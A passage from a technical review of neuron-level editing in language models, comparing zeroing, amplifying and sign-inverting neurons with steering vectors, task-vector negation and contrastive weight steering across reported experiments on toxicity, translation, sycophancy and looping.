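μ − 2.5σ ≤ a ≤ μ + 2.5σ

As in the experiment by Kryvosheieva and colleagues, the units are positions in the residual stream rather than neurons. Here they are near the end of the model.

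In one experiment, Llama-3.2-3B sorted encyclopaedia entries into 14 categories. Haider and colleagues kept only entries the model classified correctly, then tried to make it fail on one category at a time by editing 30% of the positions. The table gives the average changes. The paper gives the constant factor as 0.5 in one place and 0.125 in another.

| Edit | Accuracy on target category | Accuracy on other categories | Perplexity |
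|---|---|---|---|
| zeroing everywhere | −99 points | −91 points | +5.2 |
| zeroing within the range | −99 | −66 | +0.9 |
| constant factor everywhere | −71 | −32 | +3.2 |
| constant factor within the range | −70 | −23 | +0.7 |
| variable factor within the range | −69 | −19 | +0.5 |

The variable factor is 0 at the centre of the range and rises to 0.5 at its edges. Scaling down was much more selective than zeroing, with or without a range, but it left the target category partly intact. Using a range further reduced the side effects and barely weakened the intended effect.

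A single multiplier cannot express this condition. Suppose a neuron's activation is around 2 for sport and around 5 for business, and the edit halves it only for sport. The edit then needs a multiplier of 0.5 for sport and 1 for business. Rescaling the neuron's column in the down projection would apply the same multiplier to both, so the range edit needs extra code that checks the activation at every token.

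The table gives a rough estimate of the damage from a static edit. Applying the constant factor everywhere lowered scores on the other categories by 32 points, and limiting it to the range reduced that loss by 9 points. Most of the damage therefore came from activations inside the range, where the concepts overlap. For nearly half of the pairs of categories, their activations overlapped by more than 50%. Limiting the edit to the range helped much more on ordinary text, where it prevented about four fifths of the rise in perplexity.

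A static edit to feed-forward neurons may do less damage than this. A position in the residual stream is rarely zero, so a multiplier changes it on almost any text. Many neurons, however, have activations near zero on most text, so a multiplier changes them little. The range edit also changes fewer activations overall, so some of its advantage may come from being a smaller edit.

### When scaling down fails

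Scaling down is often too weak when many neurons support the same behaviour. If the selected neurons contribute C to the score of an unwanted answer and that answer leads the next best by L, then, ignoring later layers, the edit changes the answer only when

(1 − m) × C > L

With m = 0.5, the selected neurons must supply more than twice the lead. In the earlier example of a fact that depends on 200 neurons, halving 60 of them removes only 15% of the support if all 200 contribute equally. But a weak multiplier alone does not explain Vaddi and Vaddi's null result, because zeroing had no measurable effect either.

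Later training can also undo the edit. A halved output vector still points in its original direction, so further training only has to double the length of that vector or of the up weights to restore the neuron's effect. Zeroing the output vector makes this harder, but the neuron still activates, so training can build a new output vector from that activity. In a model without biases, zeroing the gate weights, up weights and output vector together makes every gradient for the neuron zero, so ordinary gradient training cannot restore it.

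An input can also offset a partial reduction, but it can't restore the contribution of a zeroed neuron. If a prompt doubles the activation of a halved neuron, the neuron contributes as much as it did before the edit. In a gated neuron, when g is large and positive, the activation is roughly the product of g and u, so raising both by about 41% is enough to double it.

Suau and colleagues tested AURA on Falcon-7B-instruct with 12 instructions that asked for toxic text. Without these instructions, the unedited model's toxicity score was 0.385, and AURA kept toxicity below that level for 10 of the 12. An instruction to write like a "combative, unethical, and foolish person" raised the unedited model's score to 0.767, and AURA lowered it only to 0.697. They suggest that such instructions involve concepts missing from the comments they used to select the neurons. If so, the toxic text came partly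 from neurons that AURA had barely scaled down, and scaling the selected ones down further might not have helped. Comparing the selected neurons' activations with and without the instruction would show whether it also increased those activations.

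## Scaling neurons up

A multiplier above 1 strengthens whatever a neuron already does. It helps only if the neuron is active on the input and pushes towards the right answer, but too weakly to win. Suppose the selected neurons add C to the score of the right answer relative to its strongest rival, and the rival still leads by L. Ignoring later layers, the edit changes the answer when

(m − 1) × C > L

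With C = 0.5 and L = 1, any multiplier above 3 is enough. With C = 0.02, the multiplier has to exceed 51, and the neurons' other effects would probably ruin the output well before that. If C is negative, scaling up makes the right answer less likely. If the neurons are inactive, C is zero and no multiplier helps.

Neurons that meet this condition may be uncommon, because training has already brought most close to their best strength for text like the training data. Amplification is more likely to work on inputs that were rare in training, or when someone wants more of a behaviour than the training text contains.

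### Selective Neuron Amplification

Akhtar, Pahwa and Arora (2026), in *Selective Neuron Amplification*, tested whether GPT-2 fails at some tasks because the relevant neurons are active, but too weakly. They ran the model on examples of a task, such as arithmetic problems, and on plain descriptive sentences, then picked the neurons whose average activation was highest on the task relative to the plain sentences. They multiplied those neurons' activations in one layer during a single forward pass. They describe the method as using factors of 1.5 to 3, but the main sweep covered twelve values from 1.1 to 2.4. With 24 layers and sets of 3 to 25 neurons, that made 2,016 combinations for each of 12 tasks, or 24,192 runs.

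The gains in the table are relative changes in the probability of the correct next token.

| Tasks | Probability before the edit | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| arithmetic, harder poetry prompts | below 0.07 | 27.85% (best 70.3%) |
| logic | above 0.10 | 6.8% |
| code completion | 0.32 to 0.51 | 3.2% |

Akhtar and colleagues concluded that the circuits for low-probability tasks are present but underused, while those for the other tasks are already saturated. Across the 12 tasks, the rank correlation between starting probability and gain was −0.76.

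This pattern arises partly because the gains are relative to the starting probability. A 27.85% gain raises a probability of 0.02 to about 0.026, which is a smaller absolute change than a 3.2% gain from 0.40 to 0.413. The low-probability token still gains more in log-odds (0.25 against 0.05), so some of the difference is real. But arithmetic probabilities started between 0.003 and 0.026, and even the study's best gain would raise 0.026 only to 0.044. In a preliminary test on Pythia-160M, another small model, arithmetic probabilities rose by an average of 179% but started so low that they remained below 1%.

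A rise this small doesn't necessarily mean the model is better at arithmetic. An edit that flattens the model's output probabilities makes unlikely tokens more likely, including the correct one. For example, if the model gives its top answer a probability of 0.60 and the right answer 0.01, dividing all the logits by 1.1 raises the odds of the right answer against the top one by 45%. Akhtar and colleagues don't report the rank of the right answer or a comparison with random neurons, either of which would have helped to rule this out.

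The paper also tested for side effects. Multiplying 15 arithmetic neurons in layer 8 by 2.5 lowered the fluency of poetry by 8 to 12 percentage points, while amplifying poetry neurons in layer 21 left arithmetic unchanged. The paper attributes this difference to the layer 8 change passing through all the later layers. That explanation seems incomplete, because layer 21 also writes to the residual stream that determines the answer, and its poetry neurons may be inactive on arithmetic. The size of the damage to poetry is uncertain, because the paper also describes the effect of the layer 8 edit on poetry as almost nil.

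In a further test, GPT-2 Medium labelled 200 film reviews as positive or negative. On the 66 reviews where it was least confident, it was right 34.8% of the time, worse than guessing. Amplifying neurons in layer 21, by factors of up to about 12, raised that accuracy by as much as 59.1 percentage points. No setting changed accuracy on the 45 reviews where the model was most confident. Akhtar and colleagues had found ten neurons for positive reviews and ten for negative ones, but they don't explain which set they amplified on which reviews. If they amplified the same set on every review, accuracy may have risen only because the edit pushed close decisions towards the label that most of the uncertain reviews had. If they chose the set by each review's correct label, the edit gave the model information about the answer.

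### An attention head that had not finished learning

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, tested directly whether a component that contributes little is just too weak. They used Pythia models, whose developers published copies saved during training. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a fully trained model prefers "Mary". At training step 2,000, Pythia-160M tended to prefer the repeated name, here "John", and favoured the right one in only 31.7% of prompts.

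In the finished model, one attention head does much to prevent this error by lowering the score of the repeated name, but at step 2,000 the same head has almost no effect. Dahiya and Blondin multiplied its early output by 2, 4, 8 and 16. The average score of the right name relative to the wrong one rose from −0.753 to −0.744, −0.720, −0.655 and −0.535, and accuracy reached only 36.3% at the largest factor. In Pythia-410M, accuracy at a factor of 16 was 32.7%. Copying the finished head's weights into the early model raised accuracy much more, to 68.7% in the smaller model and 89.3% in the larger one.

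If the trend continued in a straight line, a factor of about 53 would bring the average difference to zero, so these numbers alone don't show that every multiplier would fail. The head's attention is better evidence that scaling up doesn't work. At the last token, the finished head places 93.4% of its attention on the second mention of the repeated name, while the early head places 0.9% there. Multiplying the early head's output doesn't change its attention, so it only strengthens a result computed from the wrong tokens.

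An attention head brings in information from other tokens, while a neuron works on one token at a time. But multiplying a neuron's output likewise doesn't change its input weights or the line its output vector lies on. A neuron that activates on the wrong texts, or writes something irrelevant, therefore has the same problem as the early head.

The experiment also makes the GPT-2 results harder to interpret, because a component that has barely begun to learn its eventual function can produce a gain of similar size. Scaling by a factor of 16 raised the typical odds of the right name against the wrong one by about 24%, close to the average gain Akhtar and colleagues reported on low-probability tasks.

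### Language neurons

Zeroing language-specific neurons makes a model worse at that language. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (Rahmanisa, Andrylie et al., 2025) tested scaling them up instead, with 18 languages and six models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. It selected the neurons with LAPE, the entropy score for finding neurons that activate mostly on one language.

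The most effective of the settings they call amplification replace a neuron's activation with a value recorded earlier on text in the target language. Other settings use the neuron's own maximum on the test sentence, either replacing the activation with it or adding it to the activation. None of the settings multiplies the activation by a fixed number.

To compare the settings, they gave three of the smaller models factual questions in Indonesian. They counted how often the edit raised the probability of the answer in the target language relative to the Indonesian answer. Each cell shows the percentages for Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma-2-2B and SeaLLMs-v3-1.5B.

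| New value of each neuron | French | Tamil |
|---|---|---|
| highest sentence average on target-language text | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| its maximum on the test sentence | 96 / 98 / 99 | 1 / 51 / 1 |
| its current value plus that maximum | 95 / 98 / 95 | 1 / 46 / 1 |
| zero | 85 / 60 / 86 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

Tamil neurons are presumably almost inactive on Indonesian text, so a value taken from their activity there is close to zero. Adding a neuron's maximum activation is the setting most like a multiplier of 2, since it exactly doubles the activation at its peak. At other tokens where the neuron is active, it adds more than doubling would. If adding the maximum fails for Tamil, doubling the neurons' weights should fail too.

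The score is lenient because it counts any shift, however small. In the French results, zeroing the French neurons also counted as a shift towards French on most questions. Rahmanisa and colleagues edit the output of the activation function, which in a gated model is the gate value. This value is slightly negative when the gate is closed, so setting it to zero may increase it slightly.

Rahmanisa and colleagues used a more demanding test, translation from English. They named the language in some prompts and wrote only "the target language" in others. The table shows BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for similarity to a reference translation, before and after they set the neurons to the recorded values.

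| Model and language | Language not named | Language named |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Turkish | 0.7 → 26.0 | 23.6 → 28.3 |
| SeaLLMs-v3-7B, French | 0.3 → 25.0 | 30.5 → 29.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B, Portuguese | 0.4 → 12.9 | 44.8 → 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Tamil | 0.5 → 0.2 | 0.3 → 0.2 |

When the prompt didn't specify a target language, activating a language's neurons often had roughly the same effect as naming that language. It lowered BLEU in 66 of the 96 combinations of model and language when the prompt already named the language. So these neurons mostly affect which language the model writes in, not how well it translates. Qwen2.5-7B could hardly translate into Tamil before the edit, and activating its Tamil neurons did not change that.

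Effects on reasoning were small when the neurons matched the language of the test. On XCOPA, a test of cause and effect, the average change in accuracy ranged from −0.44 to +0.13 points across the six models with matching neurons, and from −5.98 to −1.43 with neurons for a different language. On XWinograd, which tests what a pronoun refers to, the change ranged from −0.76 to +1.27 with matching neurons and from −7.19 to −3.38 with neurons for a different language. Perplexity fell modestly for most languages when Rahmanisa and colleagues activated the neurons for that same language, and generally rose when they activated neurons for a different one.

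Multiplying the Turkish neurons' weights could not reproduce these results, because it cannot switch on a silent neuron. For the same reason, it would disrupt other languages less. It might strengthen Turkish where the model is already reading or writing it, but should do little to make the model start using Turkish.

### Adding the output vector directly

A neuron's output vector can also be used as a steering vector, which has an effect at every token, even when the neuron is silent.

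Shone and Dunlap found that neurons' output vectors steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained steering methods do. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons without labelled examples, using the passages that activate each neuron most, automatic descriptions of those passages, and the words that the neuron's output promotes. This is good evidence that neurons write in useful directions, but it doesn't show whether amplifying the same neurons would work, since that also depends on when they activate.

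Amplifying the Llama neuron that promotes "John" should have little effect on text that doesn't activate it, while steering with its output vector could promote "John" even in unrelated text, such as a recipe. The output vector points away from "John", so an experimenter would have to subtract it when steering, whereas amplification keeps the activation's sign automatically.

Some static edits fall between the two. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, improved the mathematics of the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B by editing its down projections to reduce looping. ZhiW (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, shows that the edit pushes the stream along a fixed direction with a strength that depends linearly on the current activations. With v for the direction and s for fixed weights on the neurons, an edit of this kind adds

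(s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + … + sₙaₙ) × v

Amplifying neuron i by a factor of m is the special case in which v is the neuron's output vector, sᵢ is m − 1 and every other entry of s is zero. The general version lets active neurons trigger an output that a silent neuron would have produced, and the change can still be stored in the weights. However, it is no longer a multiplier on one neuron, and both s and v must be constructed or trained.

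### Too much amplification

The *Neuron Persona Library* pushed Qwen3-8B by adding single output vectors to its stream, and at least 38% of the pushes produced an incoherent reply at full strength. Each push started at 1.25 times the typical length of the stream. If the reply to "Who are you?" was incoherent, the researchers retried at 1.0, 0.75 and 0.5. The 38% follows from the totals, since 884,736 pushes produced 1,891,603 replies, which means about a million retries, with at most three per push. Strong pushes also made the model erratic, and about a third of replies changed when the researchers processed the same prompts in different batches.

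These pushes are much larger than those from ordinary amplification. If a neuron's usual contribution has 1% of the residual stream's norm, it would have to be multiplied by about 100 to match the stream. Doubling one such neuron is very unlikely to make a model incoherent, although doubling thousands of them might.

Repetition is a likely symptom of scaling a neuron up, because a neuron can be activated by text it helped to produce. Suppose a neuron detects a word and adds 1.2 to the log-odds that the model writes it again, which would otherwise be −2.

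| m | Chance of writing the word again | Average run of the word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 1.4 |
| 2 | 60% | 2.5 |
| 3 | 83% | 5.9 |
| 4 | 94% | 17 |

The neuron's contribution grows linearly with m, but the runs of copies lengthen much faster. If the model always writes its most likely next token, the change is abrupt, and above m = 1.67 the model never stops repeating because another copy is always more likely than not. Tests with short answers can miss this, because the loop may start only after several sentences.

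The usable range of strengths may therefore be narrow. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a post about adding vectors to the residual stream, describes a window between steering so weak that the model recovers and steering so strong that it loses capability. It warns that steering would stop working if this window kept narrowing. The same limits should apply to scaling neurons up. Normalisation should add another limit, because it shrinks the rest of the stream as the neuron's output grows.

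Increasing the strength can also change the kind of effect, not just its size. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector that steers for a different task, and only that task, at each of four strengths. One of the tasks was to write replies with negative sentiment. In a second experiment, two vectors each steered for a different task, but their sum steered for an unrelated third task.

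Hewitt optimised these vectors to behave this way, so they show only that such behaviour is possible. A neuron's output vector comes from ordinary training and may well behave more regularly. Hewitt rejects the objection that the optimised vectors are unnatural, arguing that vectors from averaged activations are no more natural and usually steer less well. When amplifying neurons, it is safest to assume that a test at m = 1.5 is a poor guide to the effect at m = 5, and that testing two neurons separately may not predict the effect of amplifying both.

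### Learned multipliers

The multipliers described so far are large and apply to a few neurons. Training can instead find a separate multiplier for every neuron. Yao and colleagues trained multipliers with two methods. GAIN scales only the outputs of attention layers, while GAIN-FFN also scales every feed-forward neuron. For GPT-2 Large, GAIN-FFN learns 230,400 multipliers and changes nothing else. It can amplify some neurons and suppress others at the same time.

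They compared this with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that adds a small trained matrix to an existing weight matrix. They used both methods to adapt GPT-2 Large to medical abstracts. The first three columns of numbers show the change in perplexity (lower is better), and the last shows the change in accuracy on easy science questions.

| Method | Medical text | Wikipedia text | Stories | Science questions |
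|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN-FFN | −8.3% | +1.0% | −2.9% | −1.1 points |
| LoRA, moderate learning rate | −7.4% | +1.1% | −3.0% | −1.2 points |
| LoRA, high learning rate | −7.7% | +10.4% | +7.1% | −4.7 points |

At a moderate learning rate, LoRA learned nearly as much as GAIN-FFN and forgot about as little. The methods differed far more when Yao and colleagues trained the same model, GPT-2 Large, on eight datasets in turn. Perplexity on the earlier datasets was then 12.9% better than the original model's with GAIN-FFN and 17.9% worse with LoRA, or 10.2% worse when LoRA used a lower learning rate. In four other models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, perplexity was 6.6% to 8.8% better with GAIN-FFN and 19.5% to 36.1% worse with LoRA.

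A plausible reason for the difference is that each neuron keeps its own output direction and responds to the same inputs, which limits how much moderate multipliers can change the model. The multipliers stayed moderate, ranging from 0.43 to 1.57 after 24 rounds of training. Yao and colleagues instead attribute the difference to multipliers being unable to give a layer new output directions, which is doubtful for feed-forward layers. Each one in GPT-2 Large has 5,120 output vectors in a stream of only 1,280 dimensions, so those vectors almost certainly span the whole space already, leaving LoRA no new direction to add.

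Some of the learned changes were useful across datasets. When Yao and colleagues trained GAIN-FFN separately on five datasets, 20% to 40% of the variation in the multipliers was common to all five. Keeping only this common part preserved 81% of the benefit to other datasets. So the original training had not left every neuron at its best strength, and small corrections to many neurons at once could improve the model. Yao and colleagues found these corrections by gradient training on about 200,000 tokens per dataset, whereas doubling a few hand-picked neurons involves no such training.

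## Reversing the sign of neurons

A multiplier of −1 makes a neuron subtract whatever it used to add. The argument for using this to reverse a behaviour has three premises:

1. When the neuron is active, it adds a vector that promotes the behaviour.
2. Adding the opposite vector produces the opposite behaviour.
3. With a multiplier of −1, the neuron adds the opposite vector wherever it used to add the original.

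Inverting a neuron that makes a model flatter its users should make the model candid if the inverted neuron adds the opposite vector, the original vector promotes flattery, and the opposite vector produces the opposite behaviour. The first assumption follows from simple algebra. The second holds for some neurons and not others, and an experimenter can check it one neuron at a time. The third is doubtful, but zeroing the neuron doesn't require it, because zeroing only removes support for flattery, which doesn't depend on what the opposite of flattery is.

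Inversion could also weaken a behaviour more than zeroing does without reversing it. The second-order estimate predicts this larger reduction when G > 1.5H. A lower flattery score could therefore mean either that flattery has weakened or that it has reversed into candour. Candour, rudeness and contradicting everything the user says would all reduce how often a model agrees with false claims. To show a reversal, an experimenter would have to measure candour itself, for instance by checking that the model corrects false claims and still accepts true ones.

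### What the opposite vector promotes

The effect of an opposite vector is easiest to see in the last layer, where only normalisation stands between the neuron and the vocabulary. Suppose a neuron there promotes French. Per unit of activation it adds 0.8 to the score of "merci", adds nothing to "thanks" and happens to take 0.7 off "kilowatt". In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, some vectors will point away from any given direction by accident. At a token where the neuron's activation is 2, the edits give these scores:

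| m | "merci" | "thanks" | "kilowatt" | Chance of "kilowatt" among the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 1% |
| 0 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 12% |
| −1 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 42% |
| −2 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 76% |

Zeroing is enough to change the answer from "merci" to "thanks". Inversion lowers "merci" further, which no longer matters much, and brings "kilowatt" almost level with "thanks". At m = −2, the model's top answer is a word unrelated to French or to any opposite of French.

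In most models, later layers complicate this calculation. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built a model, Steerling-8B, in which it is exact. The model has a module of human-readable concepts between the transformer and the final comparison with the vocabulary. Each concept has its own direction, and each token's score is a sum that includes every concept's contribution. This makes it simple to amplify or suppress a concept, but it also implies that subtracting a concept's direction raises the score of every token whose vector points away from it, including tokens unrelated to the concept.

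A gate that limits the subtraction to tokens where the concept is present reduces the problem, because it leaves other text unchanged. An inverted neuron already has such a gate, since it adds nothing where its activation is zero. However, the gate doesn't limit how much is subtracted, and in the French example the trouble comes from subtracting too much at a token where the neuron is active. Stopping the subtraction once the neuron's contribution reaches zero would fix this, but that is the same as zeroing the neuron.

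A neuron in an earlier layer matters mostly through the later neurons that read its output. If it writes a vector w that gives a later neuron a gate reading of 2, zeroing it brings that reading to 0 and inverting it brings the reading to −2. The gate value falls from 1.76 to 0 with zeroing and to −0.24 with inversion, so zeroing achieves 88% of the change that inversion does. A second later neuron, with gate weights pointing the other way, goes from −0.24 to 0 with zeroing and to 1.76 with inversion, which makes it start firing. Training does not guarantee that this second neuron does the opposite of the first. Inversion closes some gates slightly more firmly than zeroing does, but it also opens others, and these account for much of the difference between the two interventions.

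Such asymmetries may help explain the lock-picking experiment on Gemma-2-2B, in which reversing the sign of the changes to 100 neurons roughly doubled their effect. In a more extreme case, Hewitt's vector steers for a different task at each of four strengths, so a change as large as going from m = 1 to m = −1 may not simply reverse a behaviour.

Some behaviours have no obvious opposite. Adding one neuron's output vector in the *Neuron Persona Library* produced the reply about being a smallpox virus, and it is hard to think of a reverse for that. The researchers also subtracted each vector, but the AI judge compared every reply with the model's normal answer, so its labels don't show whether a neuron's two replies are opposites. Comparing the two replies directly could test this. Many replies are stable enough to compare, since 536 of 580 clear personas came back when the researchers reran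 them in three different batches, but all the replies answer a single question.

### Flipping the negative activations

A control experiment on grammar gives some evidence about how much sign matters. In *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) studied what gated neurons do when the gate's input is negative. The Swish function then outputs a small negative number, never lower than about −0.28, which many researchers treat as "off".

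Kong and colleagues chose neurons whose gate readings have a distribution far from a bell curve. These neurons tend to give very different readings for similar inputs. In Pythia-1.4B, whose neurons have no separate gate, one such neuron separates "for" from "the" by giving both negative readings, one further below zero than the other. The researchers then set only the negative readings to zero and tested how often Llama-3.1-8B preferred the grammatical sentence in pairs from two collections, BLiMP and TSE, where guessing scores 50%.

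| Neurons whose negative readings they zeroed | BLiMP | TSE |
|---|---|---|
| none | 81.2% | 84.4% |
| the 1% with the most unusual distributions | 77.5% | 55.2% |
| a random 1% | 81.1% | 84.1% |
| the 40% with the least unusual distributions | 81.5% | 85.9% |

The last group is much larger because Kong and colleagues matched it for damage to perplexity. Editing it left grammar intact but raised the error rate on eight other tests by about 11 points on average, compared with about 4 for the unusual 1%. Mistral-7B showed a similar loss of grammar, and Qwen3-8B a smaller one. The small negative values therefore contribute to the model's performance, and an edit that reverses them is likely to do harm.

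The sign-flip control changed the sign of each negative value after Swish but kept its size. Doing this to the top 2% of neurons raised perplexity from 6.50 to 2,277. The flip did more damage than removing the negative values, or even the same neurons' positive values, which carry most of the information.

Kong and colleagues conclude that the sign itself carries essential information. They point out that the flip preserves the size of the values and so largely preserves their effect on normalisation. But flipping a value changes it by twice as much as removing it, so if the loss were quadratic in the change, flipping would raise it four times as much. Removing the negative values of the top 2% roughly doubled perplexity in Llama and Mistral. Four times that rise in loss would multiply perplexity by 16, bringing it to about 100. The actual perplexity after flipping was more than twenty times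 higher, so the larger change probably explains only part of the damage, though the loss shouldn't be expected to stay quadratic over such a range.

The intervention reversed a neuron's contribution only where the gate was nearly closed, so it did not invert whole neurons. As a result, two different readings could produce the same output, which made them indistinguishable to later layers. For example, readings of −1.28 and 0.46 normally give −0.28 and 0.28, but after the flip both give 0.28. Inverting the whole neuron would keep the two outputs distinct, with their signs exchanged, but it would also reverse the large positive values.

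Kong and colleagues selected the neurons by their statistics rather than by their role in any behaviour, and measured the effect on perplexity. The experiment is therefore good evidence that reversing neurons can do more harm than silencing them, but it did not test whether reversal produces an opposite behaviour.

### Neurons that already subtract

An active neuron also doesn't always add a vector that promotes the behaviour. People often infer what a neuron does from the words its output vector w promotes, but a neuron with a negative activation adds −w, and inverting it makes it add w.

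The "John" neuron that Shone and Dunlap describe promotes the name by subtracting its output vector, so inverting the neuron would make it suppress "John". Anyone who had measured the neuron's actual contribution would intend that result. But someone who looked only at the output vector would see a vector for something else, invert the neuron to remove it, and end up adding it in every context where the neuron used to subtract it.

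An automated description of the texts that activate this neuron doesn't help predict the effect of inversion either, because it doesn't mention John. An experimenter needs both the output vector and the sign of the activation on the relevant text. The same applies to the OLMo-7B neuron for "again", which mostly suppresses the word and would mostly promote it if inverted.

Many neurons use both signs, and Tigges and colleagues found strong effects at both ends of the range. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, treats the two signs of a neuron as separate "poles". Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. The exact share depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included,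 and inneratom-ai plan to test the 90% figure with a labelling study.

Even if the estimate is right, a neuron with two clean poles can still have two jobs. Suppose w promotes praise, and a neuron adds 3w when the model comments on a user's poem and −3w when it reviews a user's code. The edits then have these effects:

| Edit | Added when commenting on a poem | Added when reviewing code |
|---|---|---|
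| none | 3w | −3w |
| zeroing | nothing | nothing |
| inversion | −3w | 3w |

Inverting the neuron moves the praise from poems to code reviews. An average over both kinds of prompt could show no change, while a test on poems alone would make the inversion look successful. Zeroing the neuron also removes some restraint on praise in code reviews, but it doesn't make the neuron promote praise there.

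### Negative multipliers in experiments on behaviour

Most of the experiments that scale neurons for a behaviour use no multiplier below zero, including those on compliance, wrong answers and toxicity.

Wang and colleagues' repetition experiment is the closest of these studies to a direct test because it includes −1, but it compares −1 with 3, not with 0. If the average difference of 0.029 were spread evenly over that range, going from 0 to −1 would reduce repetition by about 0.007, or less than one percentage point, which is far from a reversal. None of these experiments shows that inverting neurons turns a behaviour into its opposite, or even that it works better than zeroing.

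Training the multipliers might show whether negative ones are useful. Yao and colleagues trained multipliers for the neurons of GPT-2 Large, and none became negative. But they trained them to fit new text, and reversing neurons does little to help a model that already predicts text well.

In 2024, Stoehr and colleagues used a method called activation scaling, which multiplies a few of a model's activation vectors by learned numbers. These numbers could be negative, which reverses the vector. They tested whether the method could change a model's wrong answer to the prompt "Rome is in" from "France" to "Italy". They trained the numbers to swap the two answers, leave other tokens alone and change as few vectors as possible.

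A model's answer can flip without any component being multiplied by a negative number. Suppose one component adds 2 to the score of "Italy" and another adds 3 to the score of "France", so that "France" leads by 1. Zeroing the second component puts "Italy" ahead by 2.

| Edit | Lead of "Italy" over "France" |
|---|---|
| none | −1 |
| double the component for "Italy" | +1 |
| halve the component for "France" | +0.5 |
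| zero the component for "France" | +2 |
| invert the component for "France" | +5 |

All four edits flip the answer. Inversion gives the largest lead, but it also makes the largest change to the stream. So the fact that training can flip an answer is not evidence that reversal was necessary. The method's vectors are also whole activation vectors, which combine the outputs of many neurons, so a negative number for one of them would be little evidence about the effect of inverting a single neuron.

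### Subtracting a learned difference

Two methods that use subtraction successfully are easy to confuse with sign inversion. Both subtract a difference between two sets of weights and keep most of each weight's original value.

Ilharco and colleagues introduced the first in 2022. They fine-tuned a model on a task and took the change in its weights, which they called a task vector:

τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(original)

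Adding τ to the original weights gives the fine-tuned model. Task-vector negation subtracts it instead:

θ(new) = θ(original) − λτ

where λ sets the strength. To make GPT-2 Large less toxic, they first trained it on toxic comments and then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Subtracting a random vector made no difference to either.

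A small example shows how much this differs from inversion. Suppose a neuron's output vector is (3, 1) in the original model and (3, 1.4) after training on toxic text. The difference is (0, 0.4). With λ = 1, negation gives (3, 0.6), and inversion gives (−3, −1). Inversion moves the original vector nearly 16 times as far, mostly along the first coordinate, which the training on toxic text did not change.

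The second method, contrastive weight steering, dates from 2025 and uses two fine-tunes. Its developers asked a model simple questions, once with a system prompt that requested a trait, such as sycophancy, and once with a prompt that requested the opposite. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set of replies, without the system prompts, and took the difference between the two copies:

d = θ(trait) − θ(opposite trait)

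Adding d strengthens the trait, and subtracting d weakens it. The second fine-tune also cancels out changes unrelated to the trait. For example, if both copies learn the same writing style from their training replies, that change cancels out of d.

Inversion relies on the doubtful assumption that reversing a vector for one behaviour, such as flattery, gives a vector for its opposite, candour. This method avoids that assumption by training the second copy of the model on candid replies.

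The developers compared weight steering with persona vectors, which are steering vectors built from similar pairs of replies, on sycophancy. They used test questions less like the training data than those in earlier work. The persona vectors were surprisingly weak on these questions, and weight steering did better, especially at changing the content of an answer as well as its tone. Weight steering also did better at reducing the model's habit of going along with the user in a toy problem about greatest common divisors, where the user always suggested the right answer in the training data and a wrong one in the test.

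These results are limited because persona vectors are only one kind of activation steering, and the developers checked for side effects with a narrow set of multiple-choice questions. They describe their method as fairly crude and did not try hard to optimise it, so it might do better. Their explanation is that small changes to the weights have roughly linear effects, so a small step backwards is likely to do roughly the reverse of a small step forwards. But inverting a neuron negates its output vector, which is not a small step for that neuron.

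### An edit that stopped a model looping

An edit from November 2026 comes closer to sign inversion, because it works directly on the output vectors of selected neurons. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics without gradient training. The small model tends to repeat the same few lines of reasoning until it reaches the token limit. Astra changed 0.016% of Qwen's weights. *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) gives the results on two mathematics tests (MATH-500 and GSM8K) and one instruction-following test (IFEval). The last column is the share of MATH-500 answers that reached the 32,768-token limit.

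| Model | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval | Hit the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 7.9% | 13.8% | 21.0% | 93.0% |
| edited | 48.1% | 67.1% | 62.3% | 33.1% |

On MATH-500, the share of answers that hit the limit fell by 60 percentage points and accuracy rose by 40. The model could apparently already solve many of these problems but had been failing to finish its answers. This explanation also fits Astra's failure to meaningfully improve Gemma 3 270M at mathematics, since that model rarely loops.

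According to ZhiW, the prompt mentioned looping as a possible problem but gave no solution. Astra read some of the model's outputs and confirmed that it was looping. It then generated short pairs of texts with and without repetition and used them to build a direction v for looping. Finally, it subtracted multiples of v from the output vectors of selected neurons:

wᵢ → wᵢ − sᵢv

TabbyML's *Weight-Space Playground*, a website that runs both versions of the model, locates the edit in layers 15 and 19. The edit changed 131,072 weights, or 64 neurons in each layer, since each neuron's output vector has 1,024 entries.

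The edit can reverse only the component of a neuron's output vector along v. For example, if the vector has a component of 0.2 along v and 1.0 in an unrelated direction, the edit can change the 0.2 to −0.2 and leave the 1.0 unchanged.

| Edit | Along v | Unrelated direction |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| zeroing | 0 | 0 |
| inversion | −0.2 | −1.0 |
| subtracting 0.5v | −0.3 | 1.0 |

Subtracting 0.5v pushes against looping more strongly than inversion does, and it leaves the rest of the neuron's output unchanged. No multiplier could do this, because it would scale the looping component and the rest of the output by the same factor.

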